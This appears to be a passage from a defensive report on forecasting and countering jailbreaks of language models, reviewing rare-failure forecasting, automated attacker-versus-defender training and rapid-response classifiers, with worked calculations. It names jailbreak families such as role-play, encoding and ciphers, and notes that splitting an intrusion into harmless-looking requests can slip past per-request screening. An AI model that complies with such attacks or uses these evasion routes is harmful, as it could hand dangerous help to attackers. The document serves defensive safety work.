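A safeguard that fails once in 100,000 requests will probably pass a test of 1,000 requests, then fail about ten times in the first million. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to estimate such failures from a small test in which none may occur. The method relies on variation in a model's answers, since a model may refuse the same harmful request 9,999 times and comply once. The researchers measure this chance of compliance, *p*, for every request in the test, and estimate how high it will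 be for the worst request in a much larger set.

They first convert each chance into a score that rises with *p*:

ψ = −ln(−ln *p*)

Let *S*(ψ) be the share of requests that score above ψ. Among the highest-scoring requests, the logarithm of this share falls roughly in a straight line:

ln *S*(ψ) ≈ *a*ψ + *b*

The slope *a* is negative. The researchers fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test. To find the score to expect from the worst of *n* requests, they set *S* to 1/*n* and solve:

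ψ(*n*) = −(ln *n* + *b*)/*a*

The result is easier to follow if *p* is written as a power of ten. Each tenfold increase in the number of requests then shrinks the exponent by the same proportion. In this invented example, a provider tests 1,000 requests and uses two points on the line to forecast the rest:

| Number of requests | Chance of compliance with the worst one | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁶ (one in a million) | test |
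| 1,000 | 10⁻⁴ (one in 10,000) | test |
| 10,000 | 10⁻²·⁶⁷ (about 0.2%) | forecast |
| 100,000 | 10⁻¹·⁷⁸ (about 1.7%) | forecast |

The exponent shrinks by a third between the first two rows, from 6 to 4, so the forecast shrinks it by another third in each later row. Among 100,000 requests, the provider should expect at least one that works about once in 60 tries, even though the model looks safe in the test.

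Jones and colleagues tried the method on Claude models from 2024, using automatically written requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 requests and compared most of them with results from tens of thousands. Their baseline fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten. The table converts their average errors, which they measured on a logarithmic scale, into typical factors by which a forecast was too high or too low:

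| What they forecast | Typical error | Baseline's typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of compliance with the worst request | 50-fold | 250-fold |
| Share of requests whose chance exceeds a set threshold | 6- to 7-fold | 2,000- to 11,000-fold |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer in the whole set, from 1,000 test requests | 20-fold | 300-fold |

Most forecasts were much closer than the 50-fold average error suggests. The forecast for the worst request was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when the researchers used 900 requests to predict the result for 90,000. A minority of very large misses must account for much of the average. Most of these probably involved tiny probabilities, since the average error was less than 2 percentage points. Underestimates matter because they could lead a provider to release an unsafe model, and the method underestimated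 the danger in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the baseline.

Most of these tests measured the chance that the model would produce one particular harmful sentence, which takes little computation. In a smaller and more realistic test, the researchers sampled many answers to each request and checked them for a telltale keyword. There, forecasts of the worst request's chance of success were off by 17 percentage points on average, and 75% of them were right about whether that chance would exceed 50%.

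The method assumes that future requests will resemble the ones in the test, and Jones and colleagues did not study attackers who adapt. They also extrapolated by at most a factor of 1,000, while a popular model receives billions of requests.

A taxonomy can help a provider choose *n* for each kind of attack. Suppose a provider expects a million harmful requests next quarter and, from the labels in its logs, estimates that 1% of them will use encoding. It should then forecast the worst of 10,000 encoded requests, not the worst of a million. If the test in the table used encoded requests, the forecast is a 0.2% chance of compliance. If attackers start using encoding in 10% of requests, *n* rises to 100,000 and the chance rises to 1.7%, although the model is the same. The provider still has to measure the line for each kind of attack, and it can't choose *n* or measure the line for a kind that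 nobody has thought to test.

### Searching for new attacks in order to train against them

A provider can look for failures in its safeguards and train them away, rather than estimate how often they will occur. Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models*, automated both steps using an attacking model and a defending model. The attacking model starts with strategies from ten research papers on jailbreaks and applies them to a list of harmful goals. It analyses its failed attempts, revises its strategies and tries again, while two other models judge whether the answers are harmful. The attacking model then trains on its successes. The defending model trains to refuse the attacks that worked, and also trains on harmless requests so that it does not learn to refuse everything. The researchers ran this cycle twice.

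They measured progress on 100 new goals. The attacker had eight attempts at each, and one success was enough:

| Stage of training | Goals achieved |
|---|---|
| At the start | 55% |
| After the attacker's first training | 73% |
| After the defender's first training | 4% |
| After the attacker's second training | 9% |
| After the defender's second training | 7% |

The first round of defence made a large difference. The last two rows differ by only two goals, which could be chance.

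The mix of successful strategies also changed. Fiction and role-play fell from about a quarter of them in the first round to less than 5% in the second, while neutral technical language and indirect questions became more common. Real attackers may switch methods similarly when a provider blocks one, and automated search lets the provider see some of the alternatives in advance. The attacker model also produced a strategy resembling a published method that was not in its ten papers. It may have invented this strategy, but the published method could also have been in its original training data.

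The 7% measures how well the defender resists the opponent it trained with. Wang and colleagues also tried five attacks from elsewhere, which are a harder test. The original defender stopped nearly all attempts with four of them. The fifth succeeded every time before training, 96% of the time after one round and 38% after two. The training therefore helped against an unfamiliar attack, but the success rate stayed well above 7%. Training had little effect on the defender's average score on ordinary tasks, although its accuracy on a set of maths problems fell from 75% to 68%.

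An automated search can concentrate on one family of attacks that happens to work. Sorting the results by a jailbreak taxonomy would reveal this, and the provider could then direct the search towards families it has barely tried. The provider could also use labelled logs to find which of the discovered weaknesses users are already exploiting, and fix those first. But the provider should not reward the automated attacker only for filling in known categories, because the most valuable discovery would be an attack that fits none of them. Neither the search nor the taxonomy can show whether anyone will use a newly discovered attack.

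### Responding after the first examples

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) proposed that providers watch for successful jailbreaks and learn to block each new kind after seeing a few examples, and that they rely less on building a defence that nobody can break. No such defence existed, and attackers had publicly broken some of the best defences within hours of release.

In their best method, a language model takes one observed jailbreak and writes many variants of it that ask for other harmful things. The provider then uses these variants, along with harmless requests, to retrain a classifier that screens incoming requests. Peng and colleagues tested this on six jailbreak strategies and three models. After the classifier had learned from one example of each strategy, the success rate of further attacks of the same kinds fell by 99.6%. Against altered versions, such as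 a cipher strategy with a different code, it fell by 93.6%. Adding up to 1,000 variants of each strategy to the training data lowered the average success rate across both tests from about 12%, with only the observed examples, to 1.3%.

The researchers chose the alterations in advance, whereas a real attacker can probe the new classifier for an alteration that works. They also assumed that the provider could recognise a harmful answer after the model gave it, but the classifier can't learn from a jailbreak that nobody detects.

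Providers now make similar repairs, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6, though not necessarily with this method. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers monitoring after launch, action against accounts, and tests of jailbreak severity and of how well the safeguards resist jailbreaks. Testers elsewhere measure the expert time or money needed to find a new jailbreak. These measures don't show how quickly a provider fixes a jailbreak after it is found.

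For rapid response, a more direct measure is how often attackers use a jailbreak before the provider blocks it. If each successful use has an independent chance *d* of detection, the provider will detect the jailbreak after an average of 1/*d* uses. If attackers then use it *u* times a day during the *t* days it takes to fix, the expected total is

1/*d* + *ut*

If each use of a jailbreak has a 10% chance of detection, attackers use it 20 times a day and a fix takes three days, the expected total is 70 uses: 10 up to detection and 60 during the repair. Doubling the chance of detection would prevent five uses, while halving the repair time would prevent 30. If attackers used the jailbreak only once a week, better detection would prevent more uses than a faster repair.

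Seventy phishing emails may be tolerable if they reveal a jailbreak, but seventy sets of instructions for a biological weapon would not be, and even one could be too many. Peng and colleagues accept that rapid response may be inadequate when a single answer can cause great harm.

A shared taxonomy would help a provider that has just found a jailbreak to warn others, who could check whether they already block that type. The provider could also use neighbouring entries in the taxonomy to generate variants and test whether its fix covers them. The taxonomy would not speed up detection, and providers don't need to wait for a label, since a classifier can learn to block a jailbreak before anyone has named it.

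### How the methods compare

| Method | What it predicts | Data needed | Warning time | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technique prediction | Known techniques that probably belong to an attack or will remain common | Many labelled reports or logs | None for steps already taken; perhaps a year for common techniques | Techniques with no label or no history |
| Capability evaluation by attack stage | Stages that a model could make cheaper | Typical attacks, cost estimates and realistic challenges | Can start before release | Whether attackers will use the ability |
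| Forecasting rare failures | How often a model will fail at a larger scale | Hundreds of representative requests and the model's chance of complying with each | Can start before release | Requests unlike those in the test |
| Automated search | Attacks that could work | An attacking model, access to the defended model and reliable judges | Can start before release | Attacks that the search does not reach |
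| Rapid response | Only variants of attacks already seen | At least one detected example of each attack | None for the first uses | Undetected attacks, and harm from a single answer |

Warning time before release also depends on the provider's schedule. Evaluators who get a model two weeks before launch can give at most two weeks' warning, unless the provider delays the launch.

The methods measure different things, so a provider can combine their results. Suppose labelled logs show 2,000 attempts a month to obtain a working exploit through an encoded request. Tests of the safeguards suggest 1% of these attempts will get an answer, and capability tests suggest 30% of the answers will work. The provider should expect 2,000 × 0.01 × 0.30 = 6 working exploits a month.

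If a new model raises the share of working answers to 60%, the expected number doubles to 12, even though users ask for the same things in the same way. If an automated search finds a form of encoding that gets past the safeguards 10% of the time, the number could reach 120 once attackers discover it too. A forecast of technique frequencies would stay at 2,000 attempts in both cases.

The taxonomy defines the row in this calculation and lets the provider count the attempts, while the other methods supply the remaining figures. But the calculation treats each request separately, so an attacker who splits an intrusion into hundreds of harmless-looking requests may not appear in any row, even if the provider has estimated every other number correctly.
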